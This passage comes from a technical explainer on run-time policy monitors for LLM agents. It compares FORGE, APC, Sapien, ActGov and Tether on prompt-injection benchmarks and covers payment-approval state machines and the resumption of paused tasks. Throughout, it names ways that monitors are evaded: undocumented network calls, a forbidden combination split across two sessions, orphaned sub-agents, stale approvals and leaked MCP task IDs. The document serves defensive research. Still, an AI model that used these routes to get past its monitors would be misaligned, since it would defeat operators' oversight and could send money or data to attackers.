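FORGE's guarantee holds only if every action that matters passes through the monitor and the graph includes every relevant event and link. Code can bypass the monitor by opening its own network connection outside the tools and web libraries that FORGE monitors. A missing link in the graph can hide an attack, and an extra link can block legitimate work.

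### FORGE's results

Palumbo and colleagues tested the data-theft rule in only five trials, with GPT-4.1 mini and one attack. With only a written instruction not to leak secrets, the agent sent confidential merger plans to the attacker every time. With the rule, it never sent them and still completed the legitimate email task in all five trials.

FORGE's larger test on AgentDojo used a different policy, based on where the details of each action came from. After an agent has read untrusted content, it may send information only to a destination that appears in the user's request or another trusted source. The user must also have asked for the kind of effect the action has, such as a deletion. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE identifies that file from the file listing and blocks the deletion of any other.

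The researchers ran this policy and the stricter one from FIDES on the same monitor, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. In the comparison below, all three agents received the user's request again after each batch of tool results, a simple defence against injection.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
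| With FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| With policy on action details | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Checking action details preserved nearly twice as much legitimate work as the FIDES policy, which blocks a consequential action whenever the context contains untrusted content. The benchmark counted some attacks as successes even though FORGE had blocked them. Without those, the success rates were 0.3% for the FIDES policy and 0.2% for the policy on action details. In the attacks that succeeded, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE doesn't check.

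The test results for FORGE and APC can't show which system is safer. Under attack, FORGE's policy on action details reduced task completion by 8.7 points, almost exactly the loss that Muruaga measured for APC with approvals, but the two tests used different models, and only Muruaga's simulated a person granting approvals. The attack success rates aren't comparable either, because Muruaga measured his in a separate test that inserted the attacker's call into every run, whereas most attacks on GPT-4o failed before FORGE had to act.

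FORGE's multi-agent test used MALADE, a system in which five agents assess whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. The policy required an agent to obtain a supervisor's approval in its current session before querying the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-label database. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries. With FORGE they made none, and after each refusal they obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, and the average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. The test shows that the graph can support a rule across several agents in normal use, but it included no attacker, so it doesn't show that FORGE can stop a theft divided between agents.

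### Wrong refusals and wrong permissions

The differences are clearest when the whole invoice task, including the payments, runs in one session. Suppose APC forbids combining reading outside mail with either sending outside or paying. Suppose also that the user has asked for the opening hours, a thank-you note to the supplier and the payments, and that a trusted register holds the supplier's real address and account. The verdicts below follow from the published rules, not from experiments.

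| Proposed action | Should it go ahead? | APC pair rules | FORGE data-theft rule | FORGE policy on action details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the price list to the attacker | No | Block | Block | Block |
| Have a separate agent send the opening hours | Yes | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Thank the supplier after reading its email and the price list | Yes | Block | Block | Allow |
| Include the price list in that thank-you note | No | Block | Block | Allow |
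| Pay the supplier's registered account | Yes | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Pay the account in the hostile email | No | Block | Allow | Block |

The pair rules stop every attack here, but also all the legitimate work. If the user's stated intent lifts the rule on reading and paying, APC's pair rules allow both payments, including the one to the thief. More detailed action types could separate some of these cases, but not the two payments, which use the same tool in the same way.

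The policy on action details handles both payments correctly because it checks where the account number came from. However, it allows a message to carry secret data to an approved recipient. An operator could add the data-theft rule to stop the price list from leaking, but this would also block the harmless thank-you note.

### Who writes the rules

Both systems require someone to decide in advance which combinations are dangerous. For APC, the operator assigns each tool to an action type, lists the outcomes to prevent, finds the shortest series of actions that leads to each, and checks that a rule covers it. AgentDojo's office suite, which has 32 tools, required seven pair rules and eight sequence rules. Muruaga measures coverage as the share of listed outcomes that the rules address, so a score of 100% does not measure protection against outcomes missing from the list. He also accepts that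 two security teams may classify the same tools differently. A company's own security staff would have to do this work without a benchmark that lists the attacks in advance.

FORGE's operator must write the Datalog rules and identify which sources are untrusted, which data is sensitive and which actions reach outsiders. Careful rules can help agents do their work. Palumbo and colleagues wrote several dozen rules for an airline's customer-service policy, and the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. When FORGE refused an action, it returned the reason, and the agent could often correct its mistake.

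Rules written by a model are less reliable than handwritten ones. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline's written policy into Datalog five times and tested each version in 15 simulated conversations. The handwritten rules succeeded in all 15. Two translations matched them, but the worst succeeded in 10. It refused valid cancellations because it required every customer to give a reason from an approved list, although the airline's policy required such a reason only for claims based on travel insurance.

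During development, each translation had matched a judge model's verdict on every recorded decision. But the recordings contained no cancellation that the airline should have allowed, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have passed. A company that tests its combination rules only against attacks could likewise approve a rule that blocks harmless combinations.

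## Rules that depend on the order of steps

Suppose the user approves the payment list, the assistant then changes an account number, and the finance sub-agent pays. A proper run has the same three steps, but the edit comes before the approval. Muruaga's APC has combination rules that can forbid "approve, edit, pay" in that order. But such a rule applies regardless of what happens between those steps, so it would also block the payment if the user had checked the edit and approved the list again. To allow that payment, a monitor has to record that the new approval cancels the effect of the edit.

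### The payment list as a state machine

A state is what a monitor has to remember about the past in order to judge the next action. A transition is the move from one state to another when an action takes place. A single object can have states, and so can a whole task, which might be running, waiting for approval or finished. The payment list needs three:

| State of the list | Someone edits it | The user approves it | The sub-agent pays it |
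|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted | Stays drafted | Becomes approved | Refuse |
| Approved | Returns to drafted | Stays approved | Becomes paid |
| Paid | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

A good run and a bad run then go as follows:

| Step | Good run | List afterwards | Bad run | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant drafts the list | Drafted | The assistant drafts the list | Drafted |
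| 2 | The user approves it | Approved | The user approves it | Approved |
| 3 | The sub-agent pays | Paid | The assistant changes an account number | Drafted |
| 4 | | | The sub-agent tries to pay | Drafted, payment refused |

If the user now approves the changed list, the sub-agent can pay it. The machine also prevents double payment, because it allows no further action on a paid list.

The hard part is recognising the events. An approval has to come from the user's own screen, because an agent that could report "the user approved" could approve the list itself. Any change to the file has to count as an edit, however it is made. If the list contains only suppliers' names, which the payment service looks up in the supplier register, a change to the register can redirect the money without changing the list. The monitor then has to track both the list and the register, and return the list to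 the drafted state when either changes.

Enforcing the order of steps would not by itself have protected the company in the original invoice task, because the thief's account number was on the list before the user approved it. The machine also does not detect when an approval has become outdated during a long pause.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees only the run so far and can intervene only by stopping it. The paper describes such monitors as security automata, which read a program's actions one at a time and move between states, as the payment machine does. If the policy doesn't permit the next action, the automaton stops the program. Most agent monitors refuse only the one call, so the agent can try something else.

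Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". Let $P$ be the set of runs that a policy permits, and let $\sigma_{1..i}$ be the first $i$ steps of a run $\sigma$. The policy is a safety property if

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \tau:\; \sigma_{1..i}\,\tau \notin P$$

If a run breaks the policy, it does so by some step $i$, and no continuation $\tau$ can repair the breach. Basin and colleagues (2012) give history-based access control as an example.

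"Nobody pays a list that has changed since its approval" is a safety property. The bad run would violate it at the moment of payment, and nothing the agent did afterwards could change that. "The supplier is eventually notified" is instead a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. However long the agent runs without sending a notice, the monitor can't declare a violation, because the agent could still send one at the next step. Stopping the agent would only guarantee that the notice was never sent.

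A safety rule such as "the agent may not mark the task finished before notifying the supplier" can only partly ensure that the supplier is notified. A monitor can enforce this rule, but an agent that stops working never breaks it. If the rule sets a deadline, the monitor can report a missed notice but can't keep the deadline from passing. To prevent the failure, it would have to send the notice itself. *Edit automata*, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described in 2005, can suppress actions and insert others. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a preprint on the theory of agent monitors, notes that this allows a monitor to enforce a larger class of policies.

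Information flow is outside Schneider's class for a different reason. Whether a secret affected a message depends on what the agent would have sent without the secret, and a monitor observes only the run that happened. Labelling avoids the problem by treating every possible influence as an actual one.

Many working monitors keep much less history than the theory allows. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey preprint, finds that run-time monitors such as AgentSpec and Agent-C give only one-step or short-horizon guarantees. Another preprint, *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (2026), describes monitors that check for a forbidden action within a fixed number of steps after a trigger. A task that runs from Friday to Monday can easily take more steps than that.

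### Three ways to keep the history

Three preprints propose monitors that keep more of the history. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a new policy from each user request. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the history to a fixed set of records and checks those. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies rules to what a command actually does to files and networks.

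| System | What it observes | What it remembers | Who writes the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien | Tool calls, their arguments and results | Position in the policy and earlier results | A model, for each request |
| ActGov | Tool calls and their context | Records with a limited set of values | A model proposes rules, a solver checks them and an administrator reviews them |
| Tether | System calls and network requests | A label for each file and for the agent's context | The operator, with a model's help |

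**Sapien** comes from researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and the tool documentation and writes a policy. It doesn't see emails or web pages, so an attacker's text can't reach it at this stage. A policy for "Pay my Acme invoice" might look like this:

```
list_invoices@inv . pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(matches_invoice))
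```

The dot means "then", and `@inv` saves the invoices. The predicate is a short Python function that compares the proposed amount with the saved invoices. The agent can't pay before reading the invoices, pay another vendor, or make up an amount.

Sapien turns the policy into an automaton and tracks the agent's position in it. Sometimes an action fits two positions. If the task is to forward one email and answer another, the agent's first inbox search could be part of either job. Sapien tracks both positions until a later call rules one out. When the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list on a web page, the policy contains a gap, which the model fills after the agent fetches the page.

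Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien's security by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether the policy permitted any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This test is stricter than planting an injection and seeing whether the model obeys, so the results aren't comparable with ordinary attack success rates. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, while a simple list of permitted tools ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with over 600 tools, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks and the list ruled out 32.4%. The researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at tools that the user's task needed. On each benchmark, more than four-fifths of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of content, such as what the agent wrote in a file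 it was allowed to create.

Sapien completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an unrestricted agent. The main drawback was the extra time. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, and AgentDojo tasks took 66 to 144 seconds instead of 12 to 62, mostly because the model had to write the policy. Checking a call against the finished policy took less than a millisecond unless the policy required a model to judge a text.

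**ActGov**, from the Southern University of Science and Technology in China, doesn't write new rules for each request. Before each tool call, it converts the situation into records such as "the agent has already made a bank transfer" or "an approval is still outstanding". Ordinary code computes most of these records. A model fills in the few that require reading, such as whether an argument came from the user or from injected text, by choosing from a fixed list of answers. One rule that uses these records forbids reading the account balance after a payment unless the user's task requires it.

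Because the records can take only a limited set of values, a solver called Z3 can check the rules before anyone uses them. It searches for a combination of record values that the rules permit but that breaks a stated security requirement. However, ActGov keeps only the information its records cover. None of the published records shows whether a document has changed since its approval, so an operator would have to add such a record for the payment list.

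Zhang and colleagues built the rules from half of each benchmark's attack cases and tested them on the other half, with four models. On AgentDojo, 3.1% to 6.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with ActGov. The completion rate without attacks fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. On AgentDyn, where tasks more often depend on instructions from third parties, ActGov reduced the attack success rate from between 3.6% and 11.1% to at most 0.7%. Completion fell by up to 17 points.

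The rules did not transfer well. An agent using DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 60.0% of AgentDyn's tasks under rules built for AgentDyn, but only 10.0% under rules built for AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded in the second case, largely because the agent could do so little. Zhang and colleagues describe the run-time checks as fast but publish no timings, and the model that fills in records must add some delay.

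**Tether**, which comes mainly from Google DeepMind, is for agents that run commands on a computer. It first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds any outgoing network traffic. It translates what it sees into eleven kinds of action, such as copying a file or uploading one, and checks these against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. This rule permits the upload of public files only:

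```
rule restrict_upload:
  on uploadNet(src, dest)
  if label(src) ⊑ Public
  then allow else deny
```

In the researchers' example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the inventory also copied its label, which follows the data through any number of further copies. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Dogwood, Amazon's rule language for agent histories, which by default looks back at most 24 hours and needs a separate pattern for each length of copying chain. Under those defaults, an agent could copy the inventory on Friday and upload it on Monday without being blocked.

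Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of programming and system administration. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. On the same runs, the model-based reviewer in Anthropic's Claude Code caught 91.6% of attacks and blocked 9.7% of harmless runs.

But the perfect score covers only runs whose actions Tether can model. It excludes background processes and database operations, which Tether could only block outright. The researchers also refined the policy using benchmark runs, so it may perform worse on new tasks. The test used recorded runs, so it doesn't show whether an agent could have finished its task after a refusal. The tracing tool slowed the experiments considerably, though the preprint doesn't give the delay per command.

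### A script with an undocumented network call

Suppose the assistant runs a script to tidy the payment list. According to its description, the script only formats text, but it also sends the list to an outside server. The three systems' published designs imply different outcomes, but nobody has tested the systems on this case.

Sapien would allow the call if the policy allowed the script, because its monitor sees only the call to the tool. Tiffany and colleagues state that they assume tools behave as their documentation describes. They recommend narrow tools for this reason, and in their Toolathlon tests they disabled the tool that runs arbitrary Python code. ActGov has a record for actions that send data out, but it relies on descriptions of the tools. If a description were wrong, ActGov would apply its rules to a wrong record and could allow the call.

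Tether would detect the script's attempt to connect. Because the script had read the payment list, Tether would treat the request as an upload of that list, even if it contained something else. It would block the upload if the operator had labelled the list as sensitive or had not made the server a permitted host for the task. This rule also causes false alarms. For example, a command that searches every file on the computer also reads the secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having seen them.

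Tether can check only what happens inside its sandbox. If the agent sends the list to a remote formatting service, Tether can check the upload but not what the service does with the list.

### A policy that misreads the request

Suppose Sapien's policy model misses the user's ban on Friday payments and writes a policy that permits payments once the list is ready. Sapien would enforce that policy as written, so a Friday payment would pass every check. Keeping hostile text away from the policy model prevents an attacker from changing the policy, but the model can still make mistakes like this one.

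Tiffany and colleagues found that such mistakes made some policies too loose and others too strict. In one AgentDojo task, the policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could change but not who could receive the money. Policies that were looser than necessary accounted for 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon and 1.8% on AgentDojo. One overly strict policy rejected a hotel because the user had written "London Luxury Hotel" while the database had "London Luxury". Sapien returns the reason for each refusal, but on AgentDojo only 17 of 54 refusals led to a call that it allowed.

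ActGov would make the same error if it gave Friday's task permission to pay. Its general rules would still apply, but whether they stopped a payment to the thief could depend on how a model classified the source of the account number. Tether doesn't derive its rules from the request, although someone has to set the labels and permitted hosts for each task. It also doesn't distinguish payments from other network requests, so it would allow Friday's payment if the payment service is a permitted host.

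Tiffany and colleagues suggest a separate confirmation check for high-stakes actions, and the payment-list machine could serve as that check. The finance department would write it once, and it would apply however the policy model interpreted a request. On Friday the list is still a draft, so the machine would block the payment despite the misreading.

### What a proof about a policy covers

Tether's rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. For the policy in their tests, Sistla and colleagues proved seven guarantees, including that secret data never enters the agent's context if the agent starts without any. Each guarantee has the form

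$$\forall \bar a:\; \neg\,\mathrm{bad}\big(\mathrm{exec}_{\Pi}(S_0, \bar a)\big)$$

Here $S_0$ is the starting state, $\bar a$ is any finite sequence of actions, and $\mathrm{exec}_{\Pi}$ gives the state after those actions under the policy $\Pi$. The proof covers sequences of every length, which testing could not do. A model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks every step. ActGov's solver, by contrast, considers every combination of record values for a single decision, but not a whole run.

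Neither method proves that the monitor's facts are true. Tether's theorems cover its eleven kinds of action and assume that Tether has correctly translated the real system calls and that the operator has correctly labelled the files. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated file operations and an attacking agent, but did not prove it correct. An early version failed to track hard links, which give one file a second name. On ten small test tasks, fixing gaps of this kind reduced the attack success rate from 40% to zero over three versions. A theorem about the policy would have held for all three versions, because the errors were in the translation.

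ActGov has a similar weakness when a model fills in a record. If the model reports that the thief's account number came from the user, ActGov applies its verified rules correctly to false information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an October preprint that tests history-based rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, therefore treats reliable provenance as a prerequisite for such rules.

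For the payment list, the table is enough to prove that nobody can pay a drafted list. The proof's weak point is its assumption that the monitor detects every edit. If the assistant changes an approved list through a command that the monitor doesn't observe, the list remains approved. To prevent this, the monitor can store a hash of the list when the user approves it and compare it with a hash of the list at payment, which detects any change, however it was made. The check still assumes that the user's screen showed the file that was hashed and that the sub-agent pays from the same file.

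## What to restore and recheck when a paused task resumes

If the payment list's hash still matches when the task resumes, the list hasn't changed since the user approved it. But during the pause, the sub-agent may have lost permission to pay, the user may have cancelled the task, or the supplier may have stopped using the account. The software that restarts the task may also restore outdated information or lose information altogether.

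### Four ways to resume

Engineers use "resume" for at least four operations. A program can continue a conversation by putting the saved messages back into the model's context. It can reload a checkpoint, a copy of its state at one moment, including its variables and unfinished steps. A timer can wake an agent with a stored instruction, often when nobody is at the screen. Or a new session can start with an empty context and read notes from an earlier one, as the assistant does on Monday.

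Products differ in what they save, and some combine these operations. Without further safeguards, an operator should expect roughly this:

| Operation | Instructions | Permissions | Approvals | Action history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a conversation | Return with the messages, unless the software has shortened them | Depend on the agent's current credentials | Return only as text | Returns as text that the model can read |
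| Reloading a checkpoint | Return as they were at the save | May include rights that somebody has since withdrawn | May include approvals that the agent has since used | Stops at the save |
| Waking on a schedule | Only the stored instruction returns | Depend on the scheduled job's standing credentials | A standing approval at most | Starts empty unless the job loads it |
| Starting a new session from memory | Only what the notes contain | Depend on the new session's credentials | Return only as a claim in a note | Only what the notes contain |

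A policy monitor needs its own record of the user's approval, because the model may have written "the user approved the list" in a conversation or note by mistake, or copied it from a hostile email. The monitor's record of past actions is also separate from the messages the model reads. If the monitor keeps that record in working memory, a restart can erase it even if the whole conversation is restored.

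Resuming from a checkpoint can also make a task repeat an action. Suppose the program saves a checkpoint at 9:00, just after the payment list is approved, pays at 9:05 and crashes at 9:06. After the restart, the list is marked "approved" again and the sub-agent pays a second time. The payment-list state machine would prevent this only if it stored the list's state outside the checkpoint. A durable log of events, like the one behind Anthropic's hosted agents, reduces the risk, but the log would still miss a payment if the program crashed before recording it. The restarted program therefore has to check with the payment service which payments have already gone through. If each payment has a unique reference, the service can also refuse duplicates.

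### Splitting a forbidden combination over two sessions

Suppose a company forbids its agents to both update a supplier's account and make a payment because of the same email. In Muruaga's APC, the operator would write this as a forbidden pair of action types. If $X$ is the set of forbidden pairs and $E_s$ the set of action types that the monitor has recorded in session $s$, the monitor refuses a new action of type $t$ when

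$$\exists\, u \in E_s:\; \{u, t\} \in X$$

On Friday the sub-agent updates the register, so $E_1$ contains "update". On Monday a new session starts with $E_2 = \varnothing$, so when the sub-agent proposes a payment, the monitor finds no earlier update and the money goes to the new account. Session splitting of this kind requires no forged credential and no mistake by the monitor.

Muruaga tested APC against 24 attack variants that he designed with full knowledge of the system. The monitor blocked 23 and allowed one, which split reading and sending between two sessions. He reports this as a known limitation, and his threat model assumes that an attacker can't operate across sessions. He writes that removing this assumption would require the monitor to have "durable lineage state", meaning a history that outlives the session.

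Splitting a task across sessions can also reset its damage limits, which APC sets when each session starts. An external email scores 0.78, so a ceiling of 1 lets an agent send only one per session. Five sessions could send five emails unless the operator carries the accumulated score over from each session to the next.

Data theft is a little harder to split across two sessions than the payment, because the secret has to reach the second session. If the agent must open a saved file on Monday, a well-designed monitor records a new read and blocks the later email. But if the software loads saved notes into the context automatically, the agent makes no tool call for the monitor to record.

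### Tying the history to the task or to the data

The simplest remedy is to replace $E_s$ with the union of the records from every session of the task:

$$E_{\text{task}} = E_1 \cup E_2 \cup \dots \cup E_n$$

The same record would then contain both Friday's update and Monday's payment. This also catches combinations of steps that pass no information between them. For example, an agent might delete the original of a document on Friday and its only backup on Monday, which together destroy the document even though the second deletion uses nothing from the first.

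The drawback is that $E_{\text{task}}$ can only grow. If the operator had forbidden reading outside email and making payments in the same task, an assistant that read one outside email in March would still be unable to pay anybody in June while that task was open. Muruaga's configuration for office work has only eight types of action, so a long task could soon use most of them. The operator would then have to add exceptions or close tasks early to clear their histories.

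It is also unclear when some tasks end. The invoice task could end with the payment, but the supplier might dispute the amount a week later, and a monthly payment run has no natural end. The agent shouldn't decide when a task ends, because a hostile email could cause it to declare the task finished and start another with an empty record. Instead, the task could be closed by the user, or by code outside the model after a defined event. Even then, files from the closed task remain available to the next one.

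Tying the history to the data avoids some of these problems. If the register stores the label "from an outside email, Friday" beside the new account number, any payment that uses the number inherits the label. The label still applies in a colleague's payment run next month, and a session that never uses the entry has no extra restrictions. However, every store, including memory files and summaries, has to preserve the labels. A shared notes file would collect the labels of everything agents had ever written to it, unless the software labelled each entry separately. Data labels would also miss the two deletions. An operator worried about both theft and destruction probably needs labels on data and a task-wide record of destructive actions.

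### Monday's approval and Sunday's change

APC's approvals are single-use and expire, and a hash ties each one to the action type, target and parameters. In Muruaga's tests, the monitor refused approvals that an agent tried to reuse, apply to different parameters, use after expiry or move to another session. If a task paused on Friday resumes in a new session on Monday, Friday's approval can't authorise a payment, so the user has to approve it again. This blocks the use of some stale approvals, but the user can still approve outdated information.

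Suppose the payment list contains only suppliers' names and amounts, and the payment service looks up the account numbers in the supplier register. On Friday the assistant saves a preview, including the account numbers, for the user to read on Monday.

| Time | Event | Account in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 16:00 | The assistant saves a preview that shows the account ending 4417 | 4417 |
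| Sunday, 11:00 | Another agent changes the supplier's account | 9032 |
| Monday, 9:00 | The user reads Friday's preview and approves a payment of €8,400 to the supplier | 9032 |
| Monday, 9:05 | The payment service looks up the supplier and pays | 9032 |

The approval is five minutes old and nobody has edited the list. If the approval's hash covers only the supplier's name and the amount, the payment still matches it even though the company paid a different account from the one the user saw.

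To prevent this, the approval has to cover the account number itself:

$$h = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{pay},\ \text{supplier},\ 4417,\ €8{,}400)$$

At 9:05 the monitor recomputes the hash with the account from the register, gets a different result and refuses the payment. The list could instead contain the account number, and the service would then pay 4417 without consulting the register. That payment would match the approval, but it would go to an old account if the supplier really had changed banks. When the task resumes, the assistant should therefore compare the saved number with the register before it asks for approval, and the screen should show both numbers and the source of the change. The comparison doesn't show whether the change is genuine, so somebody still has to call the supplier.

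Checking at 9:00 isn't enough either, because somebody could change the register at 9:03. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The final check is safest inside the payment operation. The register can give each entry a version number that rises with every change, and the service can refuse to pay unless the version is still the one the user approved. If the service and the register belong to different organisations, they may be unable to check and pay in one operation, so the company could instead freeze the register entry until the payment finishes.

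A short expiry time leaves less time for such changes, but it limits only the age of an approval. The account might change after one minute or stay the same for a year. Very short expiry times also mean more requests for approval, which people may start to grant without reading.

### Revocation and sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

The user might cancel the task on Sunday, when the assistant isn't running. If the cancellation is only a message to the assistant, it won't stop a finance sub-agent that is already working. The monitor needs a record of which agent delegated to which, so that it can withdraw authority from all of them, and it has to check that record before each action. DelegateGuard's grants work this way, but an exchanged OAuth token may keep working after the company revokes the original token.

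A sub-agent that keeps running after its supervisor has stopped is an orphan. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) permits a similar situation for background jobs. Under *Tasks*, its extension for long-running work, a server must acknowledge a request to cancel a job but doesn't have to stop the job, which may still finish normally. The client may delete everything it has stored about the job as soon as it sends the cancellation request. An assistant could therefore have no record of a payment job that is still running.

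Restoring an assistant from a checkpoint can also orphan a sub-agent. If the assistant saves a checkpoint, starts a sub-agent and then crashes, the restored assistant has no record of that sub-agent. It may start another for the same job, and both may pay. The Tasks extension advises clients to save each job's identifier in durable storage so they can find the job after a crash.

An operator can limit an orphan's authority with a lease, a permission that expires unless the supervisor renews it. With a five-minute lease, the sub-agent loses its right to pay within five minutes of the assistant's last renewal. But a brief network failure can also interrupt legitimate work. Neither a lease nor a revocation reverses completed payments. If the sub-agent had paid six of ten suppliers when the user cancelled, a later session would need a record of which six.

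### Rules that disappear when the history gets shorter

The user's instruction on Friday not to pay anything may be missing from the assistant's context on Monday, even if nobody withdrew it. Agent software often drops or summarises old messages because a model's context has limited space, and a note for the next session is a very short summary.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, preprint, May 2026) studies how this process loses trusted rules. It represents the agent's next action as $a_t = M(E(H_t))$, where $H_t$ is the full history, $E$ is the software that selects and shortens it, and $M$ is the model. $E$ can leave out a rule that is in $H_t$, so the rule never reaches $M$.

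He calls the desired property policy-carriage integrity. Just before the model acts, every trusted rule that might apply must be in its context. Since nobody knows yet which action the model will choose, the set of rules has to cover every candidate action $\alpha$ in the available set $\mathcal{C}$:

$$A^+ = \bigcup_{\alpha \in \mathcal{C}} \mathrm{ApplicablePolicies}(\alpha)$$

Each rule in $A^+$ must be present, must not permit anything the original forbids, and must still refer to the same people, objects and conditions. Eviction removes the rule. Semantic weakening makes the rule less strict, for example by changing "delete release files only if verification succeeds" to "clean up files when appropriate". Misbinding keeps the wording but attaches it to the wrong object, as when "don't pay this list" refers to a different list after the task resumes.

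Santos-Grueiro tested this on recorded runs of two agent frameworks. He used 1,672 points from 90 customer-service tasks in AutoGen and 324 points from five programming tasks in OpenHands. At each point he added a rule, either in a protected part of the context or as an ordinary early message, and varied the pressure on the available space:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{tokens of ordinary material}}{\text{tokens of space for that material}}$$

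At $\rho = 1$, the material exactly fills the space. The percentages below show how often the rule survived.

| How the software shortens history | Where the rule was | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.75$ | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Ordinary message | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps the beginning and end | Ordinary message | 43% | 26% | 15% | 0% |
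| AutoGen, buffer of messages | Ordinary message | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| OpenHands, rolling removal | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, rolling removal | Ordinary message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summary | Ordinary message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The summaries weakened the rule, while the other methods removed it. These results don't show how often rules disappear in practice, because Santos-Grueiro created the pressure artificially. In the original runs, $\rho$ never exceeded 0.044 in AutoGen or 0.113 in OpenHands.

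They also don't show that losing a rule leads to harm. In a separate test with five models and 90 runs, shortening the history removed or damaged the rule in all 20 runs designed to have that effect, but no model proposed a forbidden action in any of the 90 runs. One possible reason is that the tool descriptions hinted at the rules in every run.

The protected position also has limited space. Software that copied the active rules into the context without checking their length called the model with some rules missing in 25 of 48 cases. When the software checked that all the rules fitted, it stopped in those 25 cases instead of calling the model. Santos-Grueiro also outlines a fuller design, ControlCapsule, but reports no measured advantage over copying the active rules exactly and checking that they fit.

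This supports keeping a resumed task's rules in a trusted store and loading them word for word, instead of relying on a note. The monitor should enforce whichever rules it can. If it enforces a ban on payments, the sub-agent can't pay even when the ban is missing from the model's context.

### How two agent protocols identify a continued task

The current version of MCP has no sessions. According to the project's 28 July release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request is now self-contained, so any copy of a server can answer it. A server that needs to keep state between calls issues a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Because the model treats the handle like any other text, an injected instruction might make the agent supply the wrong one.

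In the Tasks extension, the server generates a task ID to identify a long job. A client sends this ID to get the job's status or result, answer a question from the server, or cancel the job. The server must make the ID hard to guess and may treat it as a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it.

*Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), an analysis by the AI security company Mindgard shortly after the July release, found no requirement in the extension to check whether the caller owns the task. The extension's proposal required authentication and authorisation checks on every task request, but the published text omits that sentence. Mindgard considers this an oversight and has reported it to the maintainers. If the payment service ran Monday's payment as an MCP task and asked the user to confirm it, a stranger who found the task ID in a log could answer for the user, unless the server had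 its own check.

The general authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) require servers to validate access tokens. But as Mindgard points out, a server can confirm that a token is valid and meant for it without checking whether the task belongs to the caller. The extension also doesn't tie a task's lifetime to that of the credentials that started it. Under the MCP proposal, each server ties tasks to callers through its own permission model. The proposal says this is often impossible, in which case the task ID is the only defence.

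The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has more detailed rules for a tool that needs an answer before it can proceed. Under MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server returns a question and the client repeats its original call with the answer. The server can attach state for the client to send back. An August draft of the MCP specification requires the server to protect this state against tampering if it affects authorisation. It also recommends that the state include the caller's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the request's important parameters. For a payment, the digest would have to cover the account number. The draft warns that these measures don't guarantee that a client can use the state only once.

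A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open standard for communication between agents from different vendors. In version 1.0, the server assigns each task an ID, and a task may also have a context ID that groups it with related tasks, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). Google Cloud's reference page, *REST Resource*, lists separate states for tasks waiting for user input and tasks waiting for authentication. A client that has lost its IDs can request a list of tasks, and the Agentic AI Foundation notes that the specification limits this list to tasks the caller is authorised to see. This helps a restarted assistant find its own work without exposing other people's. But permission to see a task isn't approval for its next action, so the operator still has to check Monday's payment separately.

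### Checks before the task continues

Code outside the model should run these checks, because the model may be working from an incomplete or malicious note. The order of the checks is based on the failures described above, not on an experiment.

1. **Verify who is resuming the task and whether they may do so.** This stops a stranger with a leaked task ID from reading results or answering for the user.
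2. **Check whether anyone has cancelled the task or withdrawn authority from its agents.** This prevents a restart from reviving work that the user has stopped.
3. **Find jobs that are still running and ask outside services which actions they have completed.** This prevents orphans and duplicate payments.
4. **Issue new credentials based on current permissions, and discard saved ones.** This prevents a checkpoint from restoring rights that the company has withdrawn.
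5. **Load the applicable rules word for word and stop if they don't all fit.** This prevents a summary from dropping or weakening the user's restrictions.
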